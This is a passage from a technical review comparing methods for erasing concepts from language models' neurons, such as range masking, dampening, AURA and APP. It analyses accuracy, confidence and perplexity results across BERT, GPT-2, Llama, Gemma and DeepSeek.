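For World and Sports, range masking avoided most of the damage. For Business, it hardly changed the loss of auxiliary accuracy and more than doubled the loss of confidence. For Sci/Tech, it suppressed the target less and harmed the other classes' accuracy and confidence more, with their confidence falling from 0.94 to 0.43. Haider and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that range masking preserved auxiliary scores better for all AG-News classes and models, but these figures contradict that.

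It seems odd that zeroing fewer activations could reduce confidence more. This may happen because GPT-2 rescales the hidden state before it computes the class scores. Neuron masking removes the largest activations, so rescaling magnifies whatever remains, and the gaps between the scores can recover. On a World story, some of those large activations may lie outside the Sci/Tech range. Range masking would then leave them unchanged while removing smaller, more informative ones, and rescaling would magnify the rest much less. The scores would be closer together, which would lower confidence without changing most labels. Comparing the length of the hidden state after each intervention would be a simple check.

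### BERT

In BERT, neuron masking and range masking have almost the same effect on accuracy. Auxiliary accuracy stays level or rises by about a point with either method, probably because the model stops giving the target label to texts from other classes. Range masking preserves auxiliary confidence better, with the largest difference on Emotions, where neuron masking lowers it from 0.88 to 0.61 and range masking lowers it only to 0.81. Range masking has this advantage for all six emotions.

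Such a gain would matter in a system that uses confidence, for example to send uncertain texts to a person. But neither method erases much in BERT. After range masking, the model still correctly labels about 61% of the target texts on Emotions, 69% on AG-News and 98% on DBPedia-14. With either method, confidence in the target falls much further, by 0.59 to 0.79 across the three datasets, but usually not enough to change the label.

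The BERT results therefore cannot show whether changing neurons only within activation ranges preserves other classes' labels when the target class is successfully erased. Selecting more neurons might achieve that erasure, and would be a harder test of both methods.

### Llama

In Llama, both methods erase the target class almost completely on AG-News and DBPedia-14, but they also badly damage everything else. Range masking lowers accuracy on the auxiliary classes by 48 to 66 points, compared with 66 to 91 for neuron masking.

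| Dataset | Auxiliary accuracy before | After neuron masking | After range masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 1.000 | 0.340 | 0.516 |
| Emotions | 0.823 | 0.127 | 0.229 |
| DBPedia-14 | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.337 |

The starting values of 1.000 come from keeping only texts that Llama had labelled correctly. Range masking helped for every target on these datasets. The largest average gain was 25 points, on DBPedia-14, which matches the maximum reduction in interference that Haider and colleagues claimed in the earlier version. Yet the resulting model still mislabels two-thirds of the other classes' texts, which makes it unusable as a classifier.

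For a comparison with steering vectors, the researchers also tried a narrower range of τ = 1 across Llama's whole hidden state, without selecting neurons. On AG-News, this lowered target accuracy by 93 points on average, about the same as before, but auxiliary accuracy by only 30 points instead of 48. The texts or prompts probably differed between the two experiments, since Llama's starting confidence on World stories was 0.71 in one and 0.94 in the other. Still, the gap in auxiliary accuracy is large enough to suggest that a wide range on 30% of the neurons is a poor choice for Llama. The researchers published their sweep of range widths only for GPT-2.

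Range masking has a clearer advantage on ordinary text. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia starts at 7.007. With AG-News targets, it rises by 82%, to 12.757, after neuron masking and by 14%, to 8.022, after range masking.

This is probably partly because the researchers estimated the ranges at the point in a prompt where Llama is about to write a news label. In the middle of a Wikipedia article, many activations will fall outside those ranges, and range masking doesn't change them. Neuron masking zeroes about 920 neurons whatever the text. A small rise in perplexity therefore shows that the intervention does little harm to unrelated text, but preserving closely related classes is much harder. Llama lost nearly half its accuracy on the other news topics even though its perplexity rose by only one point.

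The MMLU results add little information because, in the experiment with τ = 1, range masking changed Llama's score by at most 0.015 in either direction, or about three questions if the test used 200.

### Two-class datasets

Ranges gave almost no advantage in accuracy on the two sentiment datasets, IMDB and SST2. The table averages the paper's separate results for the positive and negative classes, because an earlier summary table in the paper puts Llama's IMDB results in the row for SST2.

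| Model | Dataset | Target accuracy, neuron masking | Target accuracy, range masking | Auxiliary accuracy, neuron masking | Auxiliary accuracy, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IMDB | −0.190 | −0.184 | +0.059 | +0.058 |
| BERT | SST2 | −0.051 | −0.060 | +0.031 | +0.031 |
| GPT-2 | IMDB | −0.778 | −0.758 | +0.028 | +0.035 |
| GPT-2 | SST2 | −0.165 | −0.159 | +0.026 | +0.025 |
| Llama | IMDB | −0.760 | −0.757 | −0.394 | −0.384 |
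| Llama | SST2 | −0.411 | −0.408 | −0.373 | −0.355 |

For BERT and GPT-2, this is a weak test of selectivity. With only two labels, steering the model away from one raises auxiliary accuracy, so range masking has no accuracy loss to prevent. Range masking does improve BERT's auxiliary confidence, which on IMDB falls by about 0.08 after neuron masking but rises by 0.03 after range masking. The pattern on SST2 is similar.

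The Llama results are more informative because neuron masking lowered the other class's score by 37 to 39 points, which left range masking plenty of room to help. Range masking reduced that drop by only one or two points. The most likely reason is that positive and negative reviews produce similar activations in most of the selected neurons, so a range set around one class's activations also contains most of the other's. Haider and colleagues measured the overlap between classes on the three larger datasets, and repeating that measurement on IMDB and SST2 would test this explanation directly.

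### Pronouns, punctuation, brackets and verbs

The fine-grained tests are closer to Llama's original training. Llama reads the beginning of a passage and predicts the next word or symbol. After "Myriam Steinberg was 40 and fresh off a breakup when", for example, the expected word is "she". With the top 20% of neurons chosen by the probeless rule, averaging the results within each group gives these changes:

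| Group | Target accuracy, neuron masking | Target accuracy, range masking | Auxiliary accuracy, neuron masking | Auxiliary accuracy, range masking | Perplexity, neuron masking | Perplexity, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | −0.73 | −0.73 | −0.24 | −0.06 | +2.03 | +0.56 |
| Final punctuation | −0.72 | −0.66 | −0.46 | −0.14 | +1.49 | +0.34 |
| Opening brackets | −0.70 | −0.68 | −0.24 | −0.08 | +1.69 | +0.41 |
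| Verb forms | −0.66 | −0.70 | −0.27 | −0.02 | +1.33 | +0.34 |

These are the best results for range masking in Llama. Range masking suppressed the target about as much as neuron masking did and avoided most of the harm to the other concepts in all four groups. In some cases, neuron masking wasn't selective at all. When the target was the exclamation mark, neuron masking lowered accuracy by 38 points on the target and by 59 points on full stops and question marks. With range masking, these losses were 42 and 18 points.

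For the concepts "he/his" and "she/her", the paper reports that range masking lowered target accuracy by 0.80 and 0.69 but raised confidence by 0.46 and 0.43. The two confidence figures are almost certainly missing their minus signs. With "does" as the target, accuracy on the other verb forms rose by 15 points. This is probably the same effect as in the two-class datasets, since a model that predicts "does" less often will predict the other forms more often.

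The bracket test may also depend on the kind of text in which the brackets appear. The paper's example for a curly bracket is a mathematical question written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that uses many curly brackets, while its example for a square bracket is the abstract of a physics paper. A neuron that responds to LaTeX could therefore appear to represent curly brackets. Testing all three types of bracket in the same kind of text would help show which of the two the neuron responds to.

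Range masking did far less damage here than on AG-News, Emotions and DBPedia-14, where it lowered Llama's scores on auxiliary classes by at least 48 points on average. But neuron masking also did less damage, so ranges can't fully explain the difference. The researchers changed the ranking rule, the share of neurons and the task at the same time. The ranking rule probably explains some of the difference, because probeless harmed the other pronouns less than max did.

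### The choice of layer

Haider and colleagues repeated both interventions at each of GPT-2's 12 layers, using the Emotions dataset and 20% of the neurons. The table shows their results for nine of the layers, averaged over the six emotions.

| Layer | Target accuracy, neuron masking | Target accuracy, range masking | Auxiliary accuracy, neuron masking | Auxiliary accuracy, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
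| 1 | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.68 | −0.15 | −0.53 | −0.09 |
| 3 | −0.72 | −0.51 | −0.84 | −0.56 |
| 5 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −0.59 | −0.57 |
| 7 | −0.66 | −0.36 | −0.75 | −0.43 |
| 9 | −0.51 | −0.57 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| 10 | −0.43 | −0.53 | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| 11 | −0.51 | −0.52 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 12 | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

Interventions are most selective in layer 12, where both methods lower target accuracy by 57 points and auxiliary accuracy by about 5. In layers 3 to 7, accuracy on the auxiliary emotions often falls as much as accuracy on the target, or more, with either method. This fits the activation plots, where the classes separate mainly in the later layers.

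At layer 12, range masking improves auxiliary accuracy over neuron masking by only 1.5 points on average. Surprise remains an exception, because erasing it lowers accuracy on the other emotions by 30 points with neuron masking and 27 with range masking. When range masking erases any of the other five emotions, accuracy on the rest drops by about one point at most. With only 20% of the neurons selected, neuron masking at the best layer does little harm in most cases, so a more careful method can improve on it only slightly.

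The results for surprise also suggest that the main experiments edited layer 12, although the paper describes them as editing the penultimate layer. In the main results, range masking for surprise lowers the scores for the other emotions by 28 points, which is close to the 27-point drop at layer 12 and much larger than the 14-point drop at layer 11.

At layer 10, range masking harms the auxiliary emotions more than neuron masking does for four of the six targets:

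| Target | Target accuracy, neuron masking | Target accuracy, range masking | Auxiliary accuracy, neuron masking | Auxiliary accuracy, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | −0.733 | −0.624 | −0.105 | −0.146 |
| Joy | −0.389 | −0.899 | −0.178 | −0.254 |
| Love | −0.230 | −0.699 | −0.116 | −0.409 |
| Anger | −0.434 | −0.898 | −0.081 | −0.401 |
| Fear | −0.489 | −0.140 | −0.188 | −0.063 |
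| Surprise | −0.306 | +0.063 | −0.157 | −0.095 |

Range masking also suppresses the target far more for joy, love and anger, but for sadness it suppresses the target less and has larger side effects. The average target loss minus the average auxiliary loss is 0.29 for neuron masking and 0.30 for range masking, so neither method has a real advantage at this layer.

Zeroing fewer neurons can do more harm when the neurons' effects cancel each other out. Suppose one neuron adds 5 points to the score for fear and another subtracts 5. Zeroing both leaves the score unchanged. If only the first neuron's activation lies in the target's range, range masking zeroes only that neuron, and the score for fear drops by 5 points.

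Cancellation can't easily explain the differences in target accuracy, though. The two methods should make almost the same edit on texts of the target class, because each range contains about 98.8% of the target's activations. Range masking would typically leave only two of the roughly 154 selected neurons unchanged. At layer 12, the two methods' target losses are within a point of each other for every emotion, as expected. At layer 2, however, the average loss is 68 points for one method and 15 for the other.

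Two explanations seem possible. Later layers may amplify a small difference in the hidden state into a different answer, which can't happen after layer 12. Alternatively, the code may have edited every token in these tests, although the paper describes editing only the token that yields the label. Ranges estimated at the last token would miss many activations at other tokens, so range masking would change far fewer activations than neuron masking. This would also make no difference at layer 12, because no later attention could carry edits from other tokens to the one that yields the label. Counting the activations each method changes at each layer would show which explanation is right.

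### The share of neurons

The advantage of range masking over neuron masking grows with the number of neurons selected. In another GPT-2 experiment, Haider and colleagues gradually increased the share of neurons selected to 100%. The two methods suppressed the target similarly throughout. Once the share passed about 50%, auxiliary accuracy fell steeply under neuron masking but stayed fairly stable under range masking, even with every neuron selected.

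The researchers give two reasons. A larger selection includes more polysemantic neurons, and it also includes lower-ranked neurons that are only weakly linked to the target concept. Zeroing every activation is a particularly crude rule for such neurons.

Neuron masking must fail as the share of masked neurons approaches 100%, whatever the neurons represent. Setting all 768 neurons to zero at the last layer gives every text the same hidden state, and so the same answer. Range masking leaves some activations unchanged, and these can still distinguish texts. Leaving randomly chosen neurons unmasked would also preserve some information, so the failure of neuron masking near 100% isn't evidence that activation ranges correspond to concepts.

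The result is still useful in practice. Neuron masking ruins the classifier if the share of masked neurons is too large, so users have to find the right share by testing. Range masking tolerates large shares much better, at least in GPT-2, and the Llama experiment with τ = 1 suggests that it may not need a ranking of neurons.

### Why the models differ

Haider and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to redundancy and training. BERT learned the classification task with a dedicated output head, which they think spreads each concept over many interchangeable neurons. GPT-2 learned to predict the next token, which may produce less redundant representations. They suggest Llama is the most vulnerable because it had no training on the tasks.

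They didn't test these explanations. BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture, training data and output as well as in training objective, so comparing them can't isolate any one cause. The objective also can't explain differences within a model, such as why neuron masking lowered GPT-2's target accuracy by 87 points on AG-News and 16 on SST2, since GPT-2 had the same kind of training on every dataset. To test the objective's effect, one could train two copies of GPT-2 on AG-News, one with a classification head and one that writes the label as a token, and apply the same interventions to both.

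The overlap between classes, which the researchers did measure, is a simpler explanation for how much ranges help. The table compares the share of class pairs in the researchers' highest band of overlap with the share of neuron masking's loss in auxiliary accuracy that range masking avoided. It leaves out BERT, which had no such loss.

| Model | Dataset | Comparisons with over 75% overlap | Auxiliary accuracy loss avoided |
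|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 9.4% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 24.4% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 25.9% | 57% |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 23.7% | 27% |
| Llama | AG-News | 28.1% | 27% |
| Llama | Emotions | 41.7% | 15% |

Within each model, range masking helped least on the dataset with the most overlap, as one would expect if it works by exploiting the separation between classes. Fereidouni and colleagues also observed that activations overlap considerably on some neurons and separate on others, both in the models they studied and in sparse autoencoders. However, the link between overlap and benefit is only a correlation across six cases, and GPT-2's auxiliary confidence on AG-News doesn't fit it. Comparing neurons within one model would be a better test. If overlap is the cause, range masking should preserve more auxiliary accuracy when applied to the neurons with the least overlap.

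GPT-2 on AG-News and Llama on DBPedia-14 have nearly the same share of highly overlapping pairs, but using ranges avoided 59% of the auxiliary loss for GPT-2 and 27% for Llama, so overlap can't explain everything. Two other likely causes are Llama's lower starting confidence and its ability to give answers that aren't labels. The IMDB results are consistent with the second cause. A model that ignored the review and always answered with one of the two labels, Positive or Negative, would have accuracies on the two classes that add up to at least 1. After neuron masking aimed at the negative class, Llama's accuracies add up to only 0.84, so it must have either given some answers that weren't labels or confused the two labels more often than guessing would.

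BERT's resistance may have a similarly simple cause. If the researchers did edit its penultimate layer, one more attention block followed the edit and could have restored topic information to the CLS vector, preserving the correct label even if that vector contained no redundancy. A layer sweep in BERT would help to distinguish recovery from redundancy, because an edit after the last attention block would rule out this recovery.

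## Weakening activations instead of setting them to zero

Range masking changes a neuron's activation only when it falls within a chosen range, but it sets every activation it changes to zero. Haider and colleagues also tested milder changes, such as shrinking the activation or replacing it with an average. Fereidouni and colleagues then made the size of the change depend on how strongly an activation indicates the target concept.

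### Why zero can be an unnatural value

Nothing in training makes zero mean "no signal" for a residual-stream neuron. Fereidouni and colleagues plot one neuron in Gemma-2-2B whose activations run from about 120 to 240 across the four AG-News classes. If that span covers six standard deviations, zero is nine standard deviations below the middle of the range, so setting the neuron to zero gives it a value the unmodified model would almost never produce. The max rule makes this problem worse because it favours neurons with large activations.

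*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that an unusual zero can itself act as a strong signal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much this matters. They distinguish deletion, in which the model loses information about the text, from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives the rest of the network false information. A constant is the same for every text, so replacing a component's output with any constant deletes all the information it carried. They therefore searched for the constant that did the least harm and attributed the extra harm from other replacements to spoofing.

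One study tested GPT-2's attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, replacing its output with the constant that least harmed performance increased the loss by 11% as much as replacing it with zero, and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later parts of the model, rather than from the loss of the component's information. These proportions could differ for single neurons, or for hundreds of neurons changed together.

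If accuracy on Business falls when an intervention sets neurons to zero, part of the fall may come from the unusual activation values rather than the loss of information about business. This makes erasure harder to use as a diagnostic.

### Five alternatives to zero

Fixed dampening multiplies the activation x by a constant factor:

φ(x) = αx, with α between 0 and 1

Mean replacement substitutes a constant:

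φ(x) = m

Haider and colleagues set m to the neuron's mean activation on Wikipedia text. They trace the method to *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021), which had the opposite purpose, to make the model write about a concept. It did this by fixing neurons at the values they typically take when that concept is present.

Both methods can apply to a neuron's every activation or only to those inside the target concept's range. Adaptive dampening, which Haider and colleagues introduced, works only inside the range:

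φ(x) = (β|x − μ| / 2.5σ) × x

The factor is zero at the target concept's mean and rises to β at the edges of the range. The researchers used β = 0.5.

AURA, from Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, gives each neuron a single factor and applies it on every input:

factor = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5), if AUROC is above 0.5

An AUROC above 0.5 means the neuron tends to activate more strongly on texts with the target concept than on other texts. A neuron at 0.5 keeps its full activation, one at 0.75 keeps half, and one that separates the two groups perfectly keeps none.

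APP, short for "attenuation via posterior probabilities", is the method of Fereidouni and colleagues. Inside the range, it computes

φ(x) = (1 − π(x)) × x

where π(x) is the estimated probability that the text belongs to the target concept, given that the neuron's activation is x.

Suppose a neuron has μ = 2 and σ = 0.4, so its range is 1 to 3. Its activations on the only other class have a mean of 1.67 and the same standard deviation, and its mean activation on Wikipedia is 1.2. The table compares what each method does to four activations.

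| Method | Setting | x = 2 | x = 2.5 | x = 3 | x = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range masking | zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Range dampening | α = 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Range mean replacement | m = 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Adaptive dampening | β = 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| AURA | AUROC = 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| APP | π = 0.58, 0.80, 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.5 |

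An activation of 2 is the most typical value for the target, so adaptive dampening removes it completely. APP leaves 42% of it because the other class produces that value almost as often. An activation of 3 is unusual for the target, so adaptive dampening removes only half of it. APP removes nearly all of it because that value is far more unusual for the other class. The methods differ because APP uses the distributions of all the classes, while adaptive dampening uses only the target's.

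The activation still changes abruptly at the edges of the range. Just above 3, both methods leave it unchanged. With β = 1, adaptive dampening would have no jump, because its factor would reach 1 at the edge. APP has a larger jump in this example, from 0.25 to about 3. The activation is strong evidence for the target at that point, though few of the target's activations lie above the edge.

All of these methods except mean replacement pull activations towards zero, which is a mild change only for neurons whose activations are already near zero. Halving an activation of 180 in the Gemma neuron gives 90, which is still 4.5 standard deviations below the middle of its usual values. Neither study tested the alternative of shrinking each activation towards the neuron's overall mean.

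### AURA and toxic language

Suau and colleagues designed AURA to make text generators less toxic. They define neurons as units in the linear layers outside the attention blocks, not as components of the hidden state. Using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from a collection of Wikipedia comments, they recorded each unit's highest response to each sentence and calculated how well that response separated the two groups. AURA scales each unit's output by a fixed factor, which can be built into the model's weights so that the intervention adds no computation at run time.

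In experiments on MPT-7B, an open language model, the size of the change to each unit mattered. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia was originally 5.98. It rose above 1,000 when the researchers set every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 to zero, and also when they multiplied all those units by the best single factor they found. When they used a separate factor for each unit, perplexity rose by only 0.34 and the toxicity score fell from 0.333 to 0.187. Weakening the units was therefore not enough to keep perplexity low, and it also mattered that weakly relevant units kept most of their activations.

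Suau and colleagues also dampened randomly chosen units, a control that the range studies lack. This raised perplexity but hardly changed toxicity, which is good evidence that the units they had deliberately selected had something to do with toxic language.

But zeroing activations sometimes worked better than weakening them. In Mistral-7B, zeroing a well-chosen number of units cut toxicity from 0.380 to 0.103, while AURA cut it to 0.173 and raised perplexity slightly more. Zeroing also reduced toxicity more than AURA did in Llama 2, but it lowered the model's average score on common-sense questions by about four points, while AURA barely changed that score. AURA's practical advantage is that it doesn't require searching for the right number of units in each model.

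Later work reduced toxicity more than AURA did. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) reports reductions of up to 7.5 times in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 2.0 times for AURA, and 4.3 times in Llama-3-8B, compared with 3.1 times.

AURA has two further weaknesses when a classifier has several classes. It can leave much of the neuron's activation on the target class in place, and it also weakens the activations on other classes. Neuron B in the earlier toy example has mean activations of 3 on Business, 0 on World and Sports, and 6 on Sci/Tech. If the classes barely overlap and are equally common, a Business text has a higher activation than two-thirds of the other texts. The AUROC for Business is therefore 0.67 and the factor is also 0.67, which reduces the Business activation from 3 to 2 and the Sci/Tech activation from 6 to 4. APP would bring the Business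 activation close to zero and leave the Sci/Tech activation unchanged.

AURA also does not weaken any neuron on which the target class has the lowest activations. Such a neuron has an AUROC close to zero, even though it may perfectly separate the target class from everything else.

### How APP estimates the probability

For each neuron and class, Fereidouni and colleagues estimate a density f(x), which describes how tightly the class's activations cluster around the value x. The probability is then

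π(x) = f(x) for the target / sum of f(x) over all classes

This formula treats all classes as equally common. In the example above, an activation of 2.5 is four times as likely under the target class as under the other class, which gives π = 0.8. If the target class made up only 10% of texts, the true probability would be about 0.31, and APP would leave 1.73 of the activation instead of 0.5. Equal weights therefore make APP suppress rare classes more strongly than it would if it used their real frequencies. This seems reasonable for erasure, which aims to change the answer on every text of the target class, however rare that class is.

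The probabilities also add up to one over the classes in the dataset, with no option for "none of these", so a sentence about cooking still gets some probability of being business news. The window of 2.5 standard deviations limits the harm, because activations far from the target's usual values stay unchanged.

APP is also inherently weaker on datasets with many classes. If a neuron has the same distribution for every class, π is one divided by the number of classes, so APP removes a quarter of the activation on AG-News, which has four classes, but only 7% on DBPedia, which has 14. It makes sense to change such neurons little, since they cannot separate the classes, but how little still depends on the number of classes.

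Estimating densities is the slow part because the standard method compares each new activation with every stored training activation. To save time, the researchers sort each set of activations into 2,048 bins of equal width and compare the new value only with the bin centres. With 30,000 training texts in each AG-News class, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 15. More bins would give a more accurate density but take longer, which the paper lists as its main limitation.

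APP still needs far more storage than range masking. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 neurons per layer, so APP must store about 19 million bin counts for four classes. Applying range masking to 30% of those neurons requires storing fewer than 1,400 numbers per target. APP also needs labelled texts from every class, not only the target.

### Results in Llama

Haider and colleagues tested the milder changes on 30% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows their results averaged over all 14 DBPedia target classes. Except for zeroing, the last column shows the smallest and largest rise in perplexity across those classes.

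| Change | Where it applies | Target accuracy | Auxiliary accuracy | Auxiliary confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | whole neuron | −0.98 | −0.90 | −0.44 | +5.2 |
| Zero | range | −0.98 | −0.66 | −0.36 | +0.9 |
| Dampening | whole neuron | −0.71 | −0.32 | −0.28 | +2.9 to +3.7 |
| Dampening | range | −0.70 | −0.23 | −0.21 | +0.5 to +0.8 |
| Mean replacement | whole neuron | −0.94 | −0.63 | −0.55 | +7.4 to +8.8 |
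| Mean replacement | range | −0.94 | −0.41 | −0.50 | +0.4 to +0.7 |
| Adaptive dampening | range | −0.69 | −0.19 | −0.14 | +0.4 to +0.6 |

The starting confidences differ slightly between the zeroing experiment and the others, so only large differences in the results are informative. Dampening whole neurons lowered accuracy on the auxiliary classes by 32 points, about half the loss from range masking with zero. For these classes, the size of the change therefore mattered more than whether it was limited to a range. Dampening whole neurons raised perplexity by about 3 points and range masking raised it by less than 1, so for perplexity the range mattered more.

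Dampening also suppressed the target less than setting activations to zero did. Range dampening multiplies activations by a factor α, which the paper gives as 0.5 in the text but 0.125 in the caption of the results table. The smaller value looks more likely, because range dampening and adaptive dampening lowered target accuracy by almost the same amount. If activations are normally distributed, adaptive dampening with β = 0.5 multiplies the target's activations by about 0.16 on average, so such similar results would be surprising if range dampening had only halved them.

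If α was 0.125, keeping an eighth of each activation protected a surprising amount of accuracy. This may be because Llama rescales the hidden state. Suppose the selected neurons have a combined length of 10 and the rest have a combined length of 1. Dampening reduces the 10 to 1.25, but rescaling then enlarges the whole vector, and the selected neurons still account for most of its length. Neurons set to zero stay at zero after rescaling, so they contribute nothing.

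Adaptive dampening harmed the auxiliary classes less than fixed dampening did, for a similar effect on the target. This fits its design, because if another class has the same spread as the target and a mean two standard deviations away, that class's activations inside the range keep about 30% of their value on average, nearly twice the fraction the target's keep.

Results differ greatly from target to target, which the averages don't show. Each cell below gives the change in target accuracy, then the change in auxiliary accuracy, with every method applied inside the range.

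| Target | Zero | Dampening | Mean replacement | Adaptive dampening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes | −0.995, −0.815 | −0.970, −0.282 | −1.000, −0.538 | −0.958, −0.230 |
| Natural places | −0.860, −0.489 | −0.179, −0.123 | −0.995, −0.267 | −0.243, −0.108 |
| Buildings | −1.000, −0.736 | −0.241, −0.174 | −0.292, −0.336 | −0.236, −0.130 |

For athletes, adaptive dampening is a better intervention than range masking because it erases almost as much and does less than a third of the damage. For natural places, accuracy falls by 0.995 under mean replacement but by only 0.243 under adaptive dampening. Adaptive dampening is therefore nearly useless for erasing that class at this setting, whatever its side effects.

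### The puzzle of mean replacement

In Llama, replacing whole neurons with their Wikipedia means raised perplexity on Wikipedia more than setting them to zero did. The difference was even larger with AG-News targets, where mean replacement raised perplexity by 21 to 23 points and zeroing by less than 6. These results are surprising because the mean should, in theory, be safer than zero. *Circuit Breaking* argues that the mean is a sensible guess when a neuron's real value is unavailable, and using the mean did less harm than zeroing in Li and Janson's experiments.

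Haider and colleagues do not explain this. A few extreme activations might have distorted the means, and repeating the test with medians would check that. The means might also form an unnatural combination when hundreds appear together, because each is taken from a single neuron.

Within ranges, mean replacement looks much better on accuracy. The average accuracy loss on target classes minus the average loss on auxiliary classes is 0.53, compared with 0.50 for adaptive dampening and 0.31 for zeroing. But average confidence on the auxiliary classes falls from about 0.57 to 0.07, so the correct label often remains the most likely answer while losing most of its probability. The same difference calculated for confidence is 0.05 for mean replacement and 0.32 for adaptive dampening.

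The choice of Wikipedia as the reference text may be responsible. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean replacement deletes information that varies across the reference texts and preserves what they have in common. Unlike ordinary Wikipedia text, all the classification prompts indicate that a class label should come next. A Wikipedia mean would tend to delete that information along with the topic. A mean over classification prompts from all 14 classes should preserve it and would be a fairer test of the method.

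Haider and colleagues conclude that adaptive dampening gives the best balance of all their methods. This is reasonable given the confidence and perplexity results on DBPedia, but only if one accepts weaker suppression of several targets.

### Results in Gemma and DeepSeek

Fereidouni and colleagues compared five methods on Gemma-2-2B and on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They edited the hidden state after the last transformer block, at the token that yields the label. They used three of the familiar datasets, plus one that labels words by part of speech and another that labels named entities by type. They also applied the methods to sparse autoencoder features, but the table below covers only the models' own neurons. It gives the combined accuracy score, which is the target's loss in accuracy minus the average auxiliary loss.

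| Model | Dataset | APP | AURA | Adaptive dampening | Range masking | Neuron masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Parts of speech | 0.224 | 0.063 | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.115 |
| Gemma | AG-News | 0.347 | 0.112 | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.096 |
| Gemma | Emotions | 0.051 | −0.019 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Gemma | DBPedia | 0.113 | 0.092 | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.169 |
| Gemma | Named entities | 0.079 | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.135 | 0.134 |
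| DeepSeek | Parts of speech | 0.185 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| DeepSeek | AG-News | 0.184 | 0.015 | 0.122 | 0.174 | 0.115 |
| DeepSeek | Emotions | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek | DBPedia | 0.155 | 0.211 | 0.115 | 0.149 | 0.136 |
| DeepSeek | Named entities | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.067 |

APP has the best score in six of the ten rows, but range masking and plain neuron masking both clearly beat it on Gemma's DBPedia and named-entity tests. Adaptive dampening scores below range masking in eight rows, so its success in Llama does not extend to Gemma and DeepSeek. One likely reason is that range masking destroyed much of Llama's accuracy on the other classes, so a weaker method could preserve a lot more of it. In Gemma and DeepSeek, weakening the intervention mainly reduced suppression.

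APP is much more consistent on ordinary text. It raised perplexity least in nine of the ten tests, and AURA did slightly better in the other, which was parts of speech in DeepSeek.

| Method | Rise in perplexity, Gemma | Rise in perplexity, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| APP | 0.08 to 0.57 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| AURA | 1.20 to 2.79 | 0.21 to 0.61 |
| Adaptive dampening | 0.39 to 1.16 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Range masking | 0.70 to 2.26 | 0.43 to 1.32 |
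| Neuron masking | 10.92 to 23.60 | 1.40 to 6.90 |

The large rises from neuron masking in Gemma fit the earlier point about zero, since the researchers selected the neurons with the highest activations.

### How much of APP's gentleness comes from doing less

The separate losses show that APP often leaves the target largely intact. The table compares it with range masking.

| Model | Dataset | Target loss, APP | Target loss, range masking | Auxiliary loss, APP | Auxiliary loss, range masking |
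|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Parts of speech | 0.276 | 0.699 | 0.051 | 0.547 |
| Gemma | AG-News | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.008 | 0.194 |
| Gemma | Emotions | 0.066 | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.089 |
| Gemma | DBPedia | 0.126 | 0.357 | 0.013 | 0.189 |
| Gemma | Named entities | 0.092 | 0.259 | 0.012 | 0.124 |
| DeepSeek | Parts of speech | 0.198 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek | AG-News | 0.193 | 0.303 | 0.009 | 0.130 |
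| DeepSeek | Emotions | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek | DBPedia | 0.160 | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek | Named entities | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.007 | 0.054 |

In eight of the ten tests, APP suppressed the target less than range masking did. On parts of speech in Gemma, it lowered target accuracy by 0.276, while range masking lowered it by 0.699. This weaker effect must explain some of APP's low perplexity and small auxiliary losses. Even its largest reduction, 0.356 on AG-News, is far from erasure. Other interventions lowered Gemma's AG-News accuracy by as much as 0.676, so the original accuracy must have been at least that high, and the accuracy after APP at least 0.32.

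Weaker suppression of the target can't fully explain why APP has smaller side effects than range masking. On AG-News in Gemma, APP suppressed the target more, yet the other classes lost less than one point, compared with 19 under range masking. On parts of speech in DeepSeek, APP suppressed the target about three times as much with nearly the same side effects. In all ten tests, the other classes lost less accuracy under APP for each point that the target lost.

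That last comparison still favours weak interventions, because the first part of the suppression may do the least harm to the other classes. In the GPT-2 experiment on range width, narrow ranges already suppressed the target noticeably with almost no harm to the other classes. A weaker form of range masking might therefore have matched some of APP's results in Gemma and DeepSeek. Another difference is that APP and AURA could change any neuron in the layer, while the other methods changed only the top 20% to 30% in Gemma and 10% to 40% in DeepSeek.

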